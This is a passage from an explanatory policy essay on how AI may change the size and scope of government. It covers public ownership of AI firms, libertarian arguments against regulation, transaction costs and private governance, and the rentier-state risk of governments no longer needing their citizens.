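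The journalist Ezra Klein has argued for a different approach, a "public option" for AI. The term comes from American health policy, where it means a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. For AI, the government would pay for the computers and staff to build a model and then offer it to the public. Private companies would keep all their property but face a competitor that did not need to make a profit. A public model could also serve users who bring in little money, such as small school districts.

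The difficulty with a public option is keeping up with private models. Cowen's points about government's record with software and the pay of top researchers apply fully here, because the government would run the project itself. It could save money by starting from a free model, but then it would have to offer something the free model lacked, such as guaranteed access or public oversight of its training. A public option is the only one of these proposals that necessarily adds to government purchases, while the fund would mainly add transfers.

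### The Trump administration's stakes

A Republican administration has been putting public ownership into practice while progressives have been drafting plans for it. In June 2026, *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) reported federal stakes in more than 20 companies. By December 1 the number was 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026). Many of the government's deals with private firms have been in critical minerals, semiconductors and quantum computing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

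The best-known stake is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025, the government took 9.9% of the company, plus warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. It funded the $8.9 billion purchase with grants it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Documents from a shareholder lawsuit suggest that Intel had little choice. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that the board's papers record a Commerce Department lawyer warning Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also include advice that directors consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration".

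The administration has been slower to act on AI developers. In early June, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Fortune relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to fund Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Under Bessent's plan, families could end up owning the shares, and the state would keep no lasting stake. The White House had published no details by July, and when TIME asked Trump in the fall about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

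In late November, attention moved to Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left less than two weeks earlier. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a report that Trump joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang's return. The board reinstated Huang within hours. Trump has since talked about the government taking a stake in the company, and White House officials say he is serious. But as of December 1 he had not proposed this to Nvidia, and nobody had announced a size, price or date, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026).

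Other governments also invest in AI. The Congressional Research Service describes more than a decade of Chinese state investment, partly through government-backed venture capital funds, which often receive decision-making rights along with their shares. In one study it cites, 71% of Chinese AI firms with both public and private venture funding got the public money first. Private investors may have taken the state's backing as a signal to invest, though officials may also have picked firms that would have attracted private money anyway. In 2026, Britain launched a £500 million fund (less than 0.02% of its GDP) for domestic AI start-ups to reduce its dependence on foreign AI.

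### Money and control

A shareholder has a claim on profits and usually a vote, and a government can take one without the other. A passive fund that held 5% of every AI company and never voted would add to the state's assets without changing who makes decisions about AI. Norway's oil fund is fairly close to this model. It does vote, but it may not hold more than 10% of any listed company's voting shares.

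S. 4825 would enlarge the government's balance sheet and, through votes and board seats, its scope. The US government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel mainly expands its scope. The share lets the government veto some decisions, such as moving the headquarters, but gives it no claim on profits.

Government spending as a share of GDP would reflect little of this. If Sanders's fund owned half of the AI industry, the main effect on spending would be the $350 billion a year it might pay out, about 1.1% of US GDP.

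Formal terms can also understate a government's influence. Under its agreement with Intel, the government has no board seat and must vote with the board on most matters, so its stake is formally passive. The government held no stake in Nvidia when the president took part in choosing its chief executive.

### Objections to ownership

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Huddleston and DeHaven of the Cato Institute cite their colleague Ilya Somin, who argues that seizing half the stock of major firms is confiscation, whatever Congress calls it. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill's constitutionality.

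Supporters of the bill can reasonably answer that it imposes a tax, and the Supreme Court said in *Koontz* (2013) that taxes are not takings. S. 4825 is written as an excise tax payable only in new shares, so no investor would have to surrender an existing one. But in *Horne* (2015) the Court ruled that the government had taken property when it required farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop, 47% in one year. A 50% levy payable only in voting stock looks more like that requirement than like an ordinary tax. A smaller tax that companies could pay in cash would be much safer in court.

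Trump's deals raise a different legal problem. Huddleston and DeHaven point out that no statute clearly authorizes such deals across the government. They also doubt that a company can freely refuse to give shares to a government that controls its contracts, permits and antitrust cases, and the Intel papers support that doubt.

Critics of government ownership mainly object that a government cannot fairly regulate an industry in which it owns shares. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the government's shares, and a procurement office might favor a company the government partly owned. New companies would then struggle to compete with incumbents that have federal backing.

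But the government already has a financial interest in these companies. The corporate income tax is a 21% claim on their taxable profits, several times what Altman is offering. Because the tax applies to every profitable company, the government gains little by favoring one over another, whereas a stake in one chipmaker and not its rival gives it a reason to favor that company. Sanders's plan is better than Trump's on this point, because the government would own half of every large AI company and the bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors. However, firms below the $200 million threshold would still have to compete with companies half owned by the state.

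Cato's writers also fear that a government with votes in an AI company could influence which criticisms of the government a chatbot will repeat, or gain access to what users have typed. Governments can apply such pressure without owning shares, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. But Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court, where a judge blocked the government's action, whereas a shareholder does not normally have to justify its vote to a judge. S. 4825 would make the commission publish its votes every quarter, which would expose some abuses but not private pressure from a director.

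On the left, the AI Now Institute fears that the state and the AI companies are fusing, each relying on the other for money, contracts and political support. Public ownership could speed this up. If every household received a check that rose and fell with AI share prices, voters would have a reason to oppose anything that slowed the industry, including the safety measures Sanders wants. His commission would face the same conflict because it would have to protect both public safety and the companies' solvency. A tax on energy or tokens creates a weaker version of the problem because its revenue also rises with AI use.

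According to Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor*, many progressives are nonetheless already considering how to advance their own goals with the federal stakes Trump has built up, as they look ahead to the 2028 election.

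## The libertarian case against a larger state

Libertarians make two separate claims. One is that AI does not widen the efficient scope of government, because the state would handle AI's problems worse than markets and courts would. The other is a forecast that government will grow anyway, because AI gives politicians a new excuse to intervene and a new tool for doing it. Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, holds both views.

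Wagner expected the state to grow because an industrial society needed it to, while Crews expects it to grow whether or not anyone needs it. The two claims are compatible, and a rise in government's share of GDP would fit either one, so deciding whether a larger state is useful requires other evidence.

### What a regulator can know

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody could gather all the facts a central planner would need, because they are scattered among people who know that a particular machine is idle or a particular ship has room for more cargo. Much of this knowledge disappears when officials turn it into statistics. Prices are a better way to use it. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises and users economize, though hardly any of them know why it rose.

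AI has so many uses that anyone trying to steer it will struggle to judge which ones do good. A chatbot's medical advice may be a poor substitute for seeing a doctor but a good one for seeing nobody, and a regulator cannot tell which alternative each user has. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, writes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he doubts the state can make the spread of AI "beneficial", because nobody knows what the word concretely means here.

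Hayek was arguing against central planning, however, which is very different from a rule against one dangerous activity. He also allowed that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose them. Whether a model can help a novice make a virus is largely a scientific question. Market prices don't help answer it, because the risk of a pandemic is an externality that isn't included in the price of a chatbot subscription. Hayek's argument is therefore strong against managing AI's everyday uses but much weaker against rules on catastrophic risk.

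### Whom regulation serves

A regulator who knew enough might still serve the wrong people. George Stigler wrote in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

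Stigler argued that an industry can use the state's coercive power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. Keeping competitors out often benefits an industry more than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share. Voters cannot hold a referendum on every favor, so they leave the decisions to representatives with wide discretion.

Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had fallen for decades, even though the freight they carried grew enormously and more than 5,000 applications for new licenses arrived each year. Stigler also compared the weight limits that 48 states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were stricter where railroads made shorter hauls and so had more to fear from trucks, and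 looser where farmers owned many trucks. But they were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if officials were protecting the public's highways.

A license to train frontier models would control entry into the AI industry. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted the maxim that "paperwork favors the powerful" in his testimony to the House hearing "AI at a Crossroads". The Washington Examiner op-ed *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026) accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation to protect its position.

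Anthropic might profit from a rule that also prevented a disaster, so its motives do not show whether the rule is a good one. The economist Sam Peltzman has a milder version of Stigler's theory, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which rules with real health or safety benefits can still favor large firms. Established companies can more easily afford drug trials, and many small banks closed under the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms. In this version, a rule can still be worth having if its benefits outweigh the harm from capture.

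Small firms did well in one of Stigler's own examples. The oil import quotas of 1959 let the smallest refiners import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Capture can also end. The airline controls he used as evidence were gone by the mid-1980s.

Companies also use their influence to prevent regulation. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts that Sam Altman told Congress regulation was "essential", and that within fifteen months he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. If safety rules mainly benefited the leading companies, OpenAI should have welcomed that one. Stigler's argument is a reason to distrust whatever policy the biggest AI companies prefer, including when they prefer no regulation, as they sometimes do.

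### Existing law and early rules

Crews argues that fraud, negligence and coercion are wrong whether or not someone uses AI to commit them, so AI needs no new all-purpose agency. Thierer calls a similar approach "permissionless innovation". R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* explains that under this approach, people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, while targeted laws deal with specific abuses.

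This works well for familiar wrongs. A company that uses a chatbot to deceive its customers has committed fraud, which courts know how to handle. But it works badly for disasters that would leave a firm unable to pay the damages.

Libertarians also disagree about how good existing law is. Crews wants better liability rules for harmful technologies. Ball thinks much existing law is confusing or outdated, and he especially dislikes judges and juries second-guessing how companies design their algorithms. Without regulators or juries, people would depend mostly on companies' concern for their customers and reputations, which protects customers better than bystanders.

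One argument against regulating early is that rules written for today's AI may fit future AI poorly and be hard to remove. Ball told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he worries regulation could lock society into "some suboptimal dynamic" and cause the bad outcome regulators wanted to avoid. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, urged Congress to hold off.

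Crews (2026), in *Welcome to the Machine*, finds a precedent in the separate federal agencies for communications, aviation and bulk electricity. He thinks they kept those industries artificially apart, at a cost of "untold billions", and made infrastructure brittle. One of his examples is the 2021 ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline. But federal cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines were voluntary until after that attack, so the attack is at least as good an example of too little regulation.

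Waiting to regulate can also have irreversible effects. A company that publishes a model's files cannot recall them, and an industry that has grown rich without rules can spend more on fighting new ones. Lawmakers could give early rules an expiry date, but Crews doubts that government programs really end. Governments had ended most of their pandemic emergency spending by 2022, which is some evidence against him.

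Limiting regulation may itself require federal power. Crews's paper lists overriding excessive state rules among its practical reforms, although elsewhere he recommends "competitive federalism", in which states try different policies.

### AI as an excuse and a tool

In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's two-part essay *Misalignment by design*, Crews describes how AI could become the "operating system" of the administrative state, the agencies that write and enforce rules. AI makes it much cheaper to collect information, watch people, classify them and predict what they will do. Crews expects that a government able to do this to millions of people will face immense pressure to do so. The forecast is consistent with Hayek's argument, because officials need less knowledge to watch people than to improve their lives. Crews predicts that government will make its mistakes on a larger scale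 with AI.

He also expects a struggle over data centers and power lines. In his view, politicians who campaign against data centers want to control them rather than stop them. He compares this to the Progressive Era, the period of reform around 1900, when government gained influence over the railroads, utilities and other networks that the rest of the economy relied on.

Crews regards "shared prosperity" as an excuse for a larger state. He sees Sanders, Trump and OpenAI all moving toward treating AI's gains as a collective resource, and he fears a guaranteed income for able-bodied adults that nobody could later repeal. He argues that a wealthier society should need less government and could start dismantling the welfare state.

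Crews predicts that much of the growth will come from government influence through guidance, grants, purchasing and partnerships, which he calls "regulatory dark matter." This growth would not appear in the spending share or even in a count of regulations. The Trump administration's stakes in private companies suggest that this part of his forecast is already coming true.

Crews's remedies include a ban on federal subsidies for favored technologies, private ownership of more infrastructure and less use of AI by federal agencies. Using less AI could leave government worse at jobs that most libertarians think it should do, such as catching criminals who use AI.

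In *Preparing for AI Counterrevolution*, Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute expects voters to push for a larger state, as Americans did after industrialization. Real wages rose by 62% between 1865 and 1900, and the price of steel fell from $160 a ton to $17 between 1875 and 1898. Yet the Progressives attacked the system that had produced these gains. By 1914 the United States had a federal income tax, a central bank, stronger antitrust law and the Federal Trade Commission, much as the Democratic presidential candidate William Jennings Bryan had wanted. Solon thinks people who lose out from AI, such as lawyers and indebted graduates, could form a similar coalition. He advises the industry to avoid talking about income support and to rally the 58% of households that own shares.

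Solon's history supports a prediction of backlash better than it shows that the backlash did harm. His wage figures end in 1915, just after most of the laws passed, so they cannot show what the laws did. By his figures, wage growth also slowed from about 1.4% a year before 1900 to 0.8% a year in the following fifteen years, nearly all of which came before the laws of 1913–14. Most of these reforms widened the scope of government more than its size. The income tax was the main exception, because it later paid for a much larger federal government. Federal spending was 2.8% of the economy in 1901, and Solon puts today's share at about nine times that.

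### Dean Ball's exception

Ball agrees with Crews on most AI policy but not on catastrophic risk. In his May 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity" that people must tolerate because no civilization they can imagine would survive without it. He says he is divided between conservatism and classical liberalism, a close relative of libertarianism. As a liberal, he is intrigued that AI might one day perform many of the state's core functions, but as a conservative he fears any top-down project to remake the world.

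He opposes almost all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic discrimination and misinformation, pauses in development, and taxes meant to protect jobs. His exception is for disasters that people could cause by misusing advanced AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants. He gives four reasons:

- Such disasters would be very bad.
- Defense against them is a central reason for having a state.
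- Companies would be judgment-proof in the largest disasters. In his example, an attacker uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion.
- Once models can serve as weapons, national-security agencies will get involved whatever libertarians say.

The fourth reason turns the libertarian forecast into an argument for regulation. Ball most fears that the security agencies will keep the best AI for themselves. He thinks libertarians who deny the risks gain only a little time, and that they would do better to define a narrow role for the state now, with private bodies between the government and the developers. He quotes Cowen's wish for arrangements that give governments "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control".

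Because Ball worries about premature rules, he supports ones that would help in almost any future, such as transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. He would apply catastrophic-risk rules to companies with large research budgets, because he thinks rules based on the computing power used in training will go out of date.

His strategy could backfire. One reader of the essay replied that a system for reviewing models, set up before any catastrophe, might turn into full government control under a later administration. Nobody knows whether narrow rules would satisfy the security agencies or help them gain more control.

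Ball's reasoning also supports a broader exception than the one he makes. He leaves out the danger of AI systems escaping human control because he is skeptical of it. But a company couldn't pay for a $5 trillion disaster whether its model caused it alone or a criminal used the model to cause it, so the two cases differ only in how likely he thinks they are.

### Compact's reply

Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* uses Ball's essay to argue that AI undermines his whole philosophy. Classical liberals want government to leave industry alone because competition makes everyone richer and intervention leads toward tyranny. But leaders of the AI industry warn that their technology may create a permanent underclass. Many also believe it could give one project control of the world, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If they are right, leaving the companies alone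 would allow the kind of top-down project that Ball fears.

Ball answered that he does not think a singleton is likely. He prefers the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which changed the world in ways that many people never chose but, in his view, left it better off. He conceded that a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it.

The dispute is partly about whether one developer could pull far ahead of the rest. Schneier and Sanders observe that free models are only months behind the leaders, which suggests that no developer has done so yet. If one did, classical liberals could support government action without abandoning their principles, because they have always wanted a state that stops some people from ruling others by force. The problem would be practical, since a government strong enough to take AI away from a would-be world ruler could become one itself.

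### Cowen's package deal

Tyler Cowen had stopped expecting government to shrink long before these debates. In *The Paradox of Libertarianism* (2007), an essay for the Cato Institute's online magazine, Cato Unbound, he wrote that the libertarian movement's significant achievement was "Bigger government". He argued that lower inflation, lower top tax rates and the retreat of central planning had made people richer. Richer countries can afford more government, and people demand more of it when it works better. Cowen called greater wealth and bigger government a package deal and advised libertarians to accept it.

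Tyler Cowen proposed "state capacity libertarianism" in the Marginal Revolution post *What libertarianism has become and will become* (2020). State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Cowen wants a state strong enough to support markets, build infrastructure, protect public health and defend its allies. He distinguishes a strong state from a very large one, and thinks Denmark should have a smaller government. He blames many American failures on excess regulation and many others, including traffic congestion and poor schools, on weak state capacity.

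Cowen's 2007 argument implies that government will grow if AI makes people much richer, especially through more transfers, because he thinks people have a deep impulse to spend new wealth on transfers. Crews may be right that a richer society needs less government, but people could still want more of it.

The law professor Ilya Somin replied in *Does Libertarian Success Just Produce More Government* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that wealth lets people buy more of everything, so they will spend it on government only if they prefer that to the alternatives. If better government created demand for more, he argued, government should have grown where libertarian reforms had worked, such as in monetary policy. Instead it grew in areas those reforms had barely touched, including Social Security and medical care. Somin also pointed to Ireland, New Zealand and Australia as countries that had moved a long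 way toward free markets.

Rich countries have become much richer since 1980 while their spending share has stayed nearly flat, which gives Somin some support. But a flat share of a growing economy still pays for more government, so Cowen is right on that point. Ireland soon became an awkward example for Somin because of how much its government spent rescuing banks in the global financial crisis.

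Other free-market economists objected to Cowen's confidence in strong states. According to an article from the American Institute for Economic Research, wealth leads to state capacity, not the reverse. A rich country with a weak state attracts conquerors, so it either builds a strong state or disappears. Researchers then see only rich countries with strong states and may wrongly conclude that strong states made them rich. On this account, AI wealth would bring stronger states even if those states did nothing for growth. David Henderson, writing for the Hoover Institution, adds that a high-capacity state has latent power that it can easily misuse.

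### Government failure against market failure

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized what he called the "nirvana" approach to policy, which compares real institutions with ideal ones. Supporters of regulation do this when they list the market's failures and assume that regulators will be competent, as do libertarians when they list regulators' failures and assume that the problem would stay small without regulation.

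In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, safeguards cost $2 billion a year. If they work, they halve the 0.1% yearly chance of disaster, preventing $5 billion a year in expected damage. A regulator therefore does more good than harm if the safeguards it picks work more than 40% of the time, or more than 60% if paperwork and delay cost another $1 billion a year. But if the yearly chance of disaster is only 0.01%, halving it saves just $0.5 billion a year, and even a perfect regulator would waste money. Disagreement about catastrophic-risk rules is therefore at least as much about how dangerous AI is as about how badly governments regulate.

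For everyday uses of AI, libertarians have the stronger case, because customers can switch products, courts can compensate most victims, and regulators know least about the circumstances that matter.

Government's competence also varies with the task. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at Crews's think tank, argues in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a public AI model would be obsolete before it was finished. He cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov and the billions that the tax agency needed to update its systems, some of which were written in a nearly extinct programming language. But he says government is "pretty good" at running programs with well-defined rules, such as sending out Social Security checks.

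Social spending, much of it on programs of that kind, accounts for nearly all of the net growth in government spending as a share of GDP in rich countries since 1960. Government incompetence is therefore a weak objection to paying households a share of AI's profits. Crews's main objection is that such payments make people dependent on politicians, and this objection applies even if the government runs the program well.

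## The view that AI will weaken or replace parts of the state

Crews and Cowen both expect government to grow as AI spreads, although Crews regrets it more. Other writers think AI will affect government differently than industrialization did. Industrialization created more conflicts that people could not settle privately and made governments depend on millions of workers and soldiers, but AI could reverse both changes.

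### Coase's reasoning applied to government

In 1937, Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work well. A company could hire contractors for every task, but it would have to find them, agree on prices and check their work. When these transaction costs are high, it is cheaper to employ people and tell them what to do. Coase concluded that a firm grows until doing one more task in-house costs as much as buying it on the market.

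Samuel Hammond applies this reasoning to government in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays published by the Foundation for American Innovation. Landowners could in principle negotiate the route of a road among themselves, but there are too many of them. People could own rights over the air and sell polluters permission to use it, but a pollution tax is much easier to run. On this account, government grew because industrial society was complex and private agreements were hard to reach.

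AI could make private agreements cheaper to arrange. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) suggests that AI agents could gather the information, negotiate the terms and enforce the result. Suppose a factory's smoke does $50 of damage to each of 1,000 neighbors, and a $20,000 filter would stop it. If signing up each neighbor costs $100, a private deal costs $100,000 to arrange, so nobody makes one. A regulator that spends $10,000 to make the factory install the filter leaves society $20,000 better off. If AI agents could sign up the neighbors for $1 each, a private deal would leave society $29,000 better off, so the regulator would no longer be worth having.

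Easy bargaining would not guarantee a deal, however, because each neighbor could tell their agent to let the others pay for the filter. It also would not enable an AI developer to pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

Hammond's real-world example is the taxi. Cities had regulated taxis partly because it was hard to find a driver, agree on a fare and check a stranger's reputation, and Uber and Lyft made all three easy. By his figures, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and private platforms took over much of the work of a public commission. But the city went on to regulate ride-hailing too, capping the number of vehicles in 2018 and then setting minimum pay for drivers.

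In the third essay of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond imagines private services replacing many functions of American government by 2040 if the government hardly adapts. Private AI judges settle disputes in an afternoon, insurers and platforms monitor the safety of food and workplaces, and neighborhoods run their own drones and cameras. Many families leave public schools for AI tutors. He compares this to an airport, where travelers accept searches and face scanners that they would not tolerate on the street. Private organizations can demand more of people than governments, partly because constitutional rights mainly restrain governments.

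Most of this would narrow the scope of government without much effect on its size. Taxi licensing and product inspection cost very little, although schools are expensive. Hammond also expects the federal government to hand much of its administration to contractors, whose bills would still count as public spending. Social spending makes up more than half of the budget in rich countries, and some of the money for it comes from people who would not agree to pay, even if AI agents made bargaining with them very cheap.

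Lower transaction costs can also enlarge the state. Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. Railroads and telegraph lines reached different parts of the country at different times, so the researchers could study what happened when politicians became able to monitor distant officials. Politicians who could not do so had relied on small networks of people they trusted. The researchers found that better monitoring was an important cause of bureaucratic growth.

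This is some of the best evidence in Hammond's essays, and it points toward a larger state. He expects AI to weaken liberal governments anyway, because businesses will adopt it faster than governments will and because legal rights prevent governments from using it in the most intrusive ways. The Fifth Amendment, for example, protects an accused person from having to take a reliable AI lie-detector test. Those limits may restrain governments less than he thinks, since US agencies already buy data that private companies collect.

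### Overloaded courts and agencies

AI also makes it easier to burden the state. Preparing a lawsuit or a permit application takes hours of skilled work, which has limited how many people file. If a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and AI raises the number of new cases from 900 to 3,000, the backlog grows by 2,000 cases every year, and people who can afford private arbitration will use it instead.

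Hammond forecasts that this will happen to American courts in the early 2030s. He expects a backlog of new drugs at the Food and Drug Administration, and he expects some regulators to be overwhelmed by requests, like a website under a denial-of-service attack. He also expects the tax agency to audit far fewer returns, as income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants arrange their clients' affairs through complicated partnerships.

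The forecast depends on government failing to adapt while everyone else adopts AI. Courts could use AI to sort filings, or raise filing fees. Bullock and colleagues, including Hammond, describe how AI could improve tax collection. The IRS audits many people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. More capable AI could check the complicated returns of the rich.

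Even if Hammond is right, overload would not necessarily make government smaller. A court with a ten-year backlog costs as much to run as one without, and legislators might respond by hiring more judges. Cheaper administration could also raise or lower spending.

### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues build on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that freedom survives only where the state and society have roughly equal power. An "absent Leviathan" is a state too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect rights. A "despotic Leviathan" is strong enough to suppress society. Few countries have stayed between these extremes for long, because governments and private groups both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly help one of them.

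AI could lead to a despotic Leviathan by letting officials see and punish much more. Police usually look at camera footage after someone reports a crime, but software could check every feed live. Minor offenses that officers now ignore would then bring automatic penalties. In 2022, for instance, Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Automating government offices could also let a handful of people control a whole agency.

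An absent Leviathan could emerge if AI spread faster outside government than inside it. People could use AI to hide income in elaborate financial structures, invent false identities or organize an insurgency. Governments might be unable to follow even honest activity once billions of AI agents were acting for their users. A government that could not collect taxes or keep order would lose legitimacy, and people would become less willing to obey it.

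A state could grow stronger in some ways and weaker in others at the same time. Bullock and colleagues point out that electronic payments have made it harder to run a black market in countries like India, while cryptocurrencies have given money launderers new ways to avoid detection.

Hammond illustrates the choice in the opening essay of *AI and Leviathan* by imagining that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could stop caring about privacy, they could wear lead underwear and rebuild their walls, or the state could inspect everyone's glasses and punish misuse. Only inspection requires a larger state, so AI's effect on government will depend partly on how good and cheap private defenses are. For example, software that repairs security flaws automatically would reduce the need for officials to control who can use hacking tools.

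The corridor helps organize the dangers, but it does not predict which one will prevail, since more surveillance and more disorder would both fit it. It is also about power, which can change without any change in spending. A despotic government that replaced police officers with cameras might even spend less.

### What governments need people for

Society can balance the state only while it has some power over the state. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment made democracy more likely, because industrial workers could mobilize in large numbers and were hard to suppress. Several writers fear that AI will take this kind of power away.

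A government needs citizens to produce the income it taxes, fight its wars and staff its offices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence may have done more than elections to make states serve their people. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers who will follow orders. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) adds that European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which would have disrupted industry.

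If AI and robots did the work of the economy, the military and the bureaucracy, a government could function without most of its citizens. Its revenue would come mainly from AI profits. That would be a large change for the United States and Britain. The United States relies mostly on taxes on labor, and Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, estimates that such taxes provide 46% of Britain's revenue. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, conclude that governments would lose their financial reason to invest in people.

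These writers agree about the danger but describe different governments. Drago and Laine expect states to slash spending on schools and welfare because that spending would no longer bring in revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think a state could collect more tax and run better services than today while its citizens lost any real influence over it.

Carvalho describes an extreme scenario in which the tax base disappears. Today, a rich family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and the things it buys. If the family converted the factory to make robots, and the robots grew its food and ran its household, there would be no sales or wages to tax. But a government could still tax the land and the factory. The family would also give up the benefits of trade, since even the best-equipped household is unlikely to make everything as cheaply as specialists do.

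Carvalho also worries, more plausibly, that a government in need of money would have to make a deal with the AI industry, which would gain a say in what the government funds. The budget might not shrink in that case, but officials would answer to a few companies.

### Evidence from oil-rich states

Some governments already get much of their revenue from oil or other natural resources rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, because this kind of income is known as rent. Drago and Laine put oil's share of government revenue at about 75% in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway.

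*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews more than a decade of research and finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Among countries that began under authoritarian rule, none with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic between 1960 and 2008. The Gulf monarchies all remained monarchies. Ross notes that companies explore less in badly governed countries, so any reverse causation from bad government to oil production would make the resource curse look weaker than it is.

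The evidence on welfare is much less bleak. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each of them since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI tokens, groups Oman with countries where most citizens live in "abject poverty", which contradicts Eibl and Hertog's account.

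Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the fact that Oman's rulers feared an organized movement that wanted to overthrow them. Oil money let the rulers win over the movement's potential supporters with public services while keeping control of policy. When the researchers tested this explanation on countries around the world, they found that secondary-school enrollment was about 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years in oil-rich states that faced such a threat than in those that did not.

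A government that does not need its citizens' taxes may still spend heavily on them if they could threaten its rule. Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and armed drones would remove that threat, after which rulers could withdraw the benefits. Rulers might not do this quickly, because cutting an established program gives opponents something to rally around (Eibl and Hertog).

Norway is the hopeful case because it remains one of the world's strongest democracies even with an oil fund that was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, and it had honest officials and an active press long before it found oil. According to Ross, some studies of oil in other democracies find that it makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few suggest that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions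 and harms weaker ones.

If AI followed the same pattern, it would tend to entrench whatever kind of government a country already had, which would be better for Americans than for people in China.

The comparison with oil states has serious limits, however. Norwegians still have jobs, and most of their government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so Norway's example does not show whether democracy would survive if human labor lost its value. The Gulf monarchies still need human soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse an order. AI could be worse than oil in these respects. It also would not run out, whereas the prospect of oil running out gives rulers a reason to train their people for other work.

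Unlike oil fields, which cannot move abroad and which the government owns in most oil states, the leading AI models belong to private companies that can shift profits between countries. A government that depended on AI profits for revenue might therefore have less bargaining power with AI companies than a Gulf monarch has with an oil company.

### Whether votes would be enough

The main reply to the bargaining-power argument is that people would still have the vote if their labor lost its value. Pensioners do little paid work and hardly ever serve as soldiers, yet pensions account for much of the growth in social spending since 1960, and politicians who cut them risk losing office. If AI did most of the work, nearly everyone would depend on transfers as pensioners do now. On this reasoning, voters would demand a larger state.

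Pensioners are an imperfect example, since they have usually paid taxes for decades and today's workers expect to retire one day. Governments also still need those workers. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but would decide less. Politicians would rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is, and voters would struggle to follow any of it.

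Citizens also need a way to enforce election results. If a president loses an election and refuses to leave office, citizens can strike or stop paying taxes, and soldiers can refuse to fire on protesters. AI would weaken all of these checks. Dorrell notes that Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023, and American dockworkers won limits on automation the following year. Both groups won by striking, which works only while employers need the strikers.

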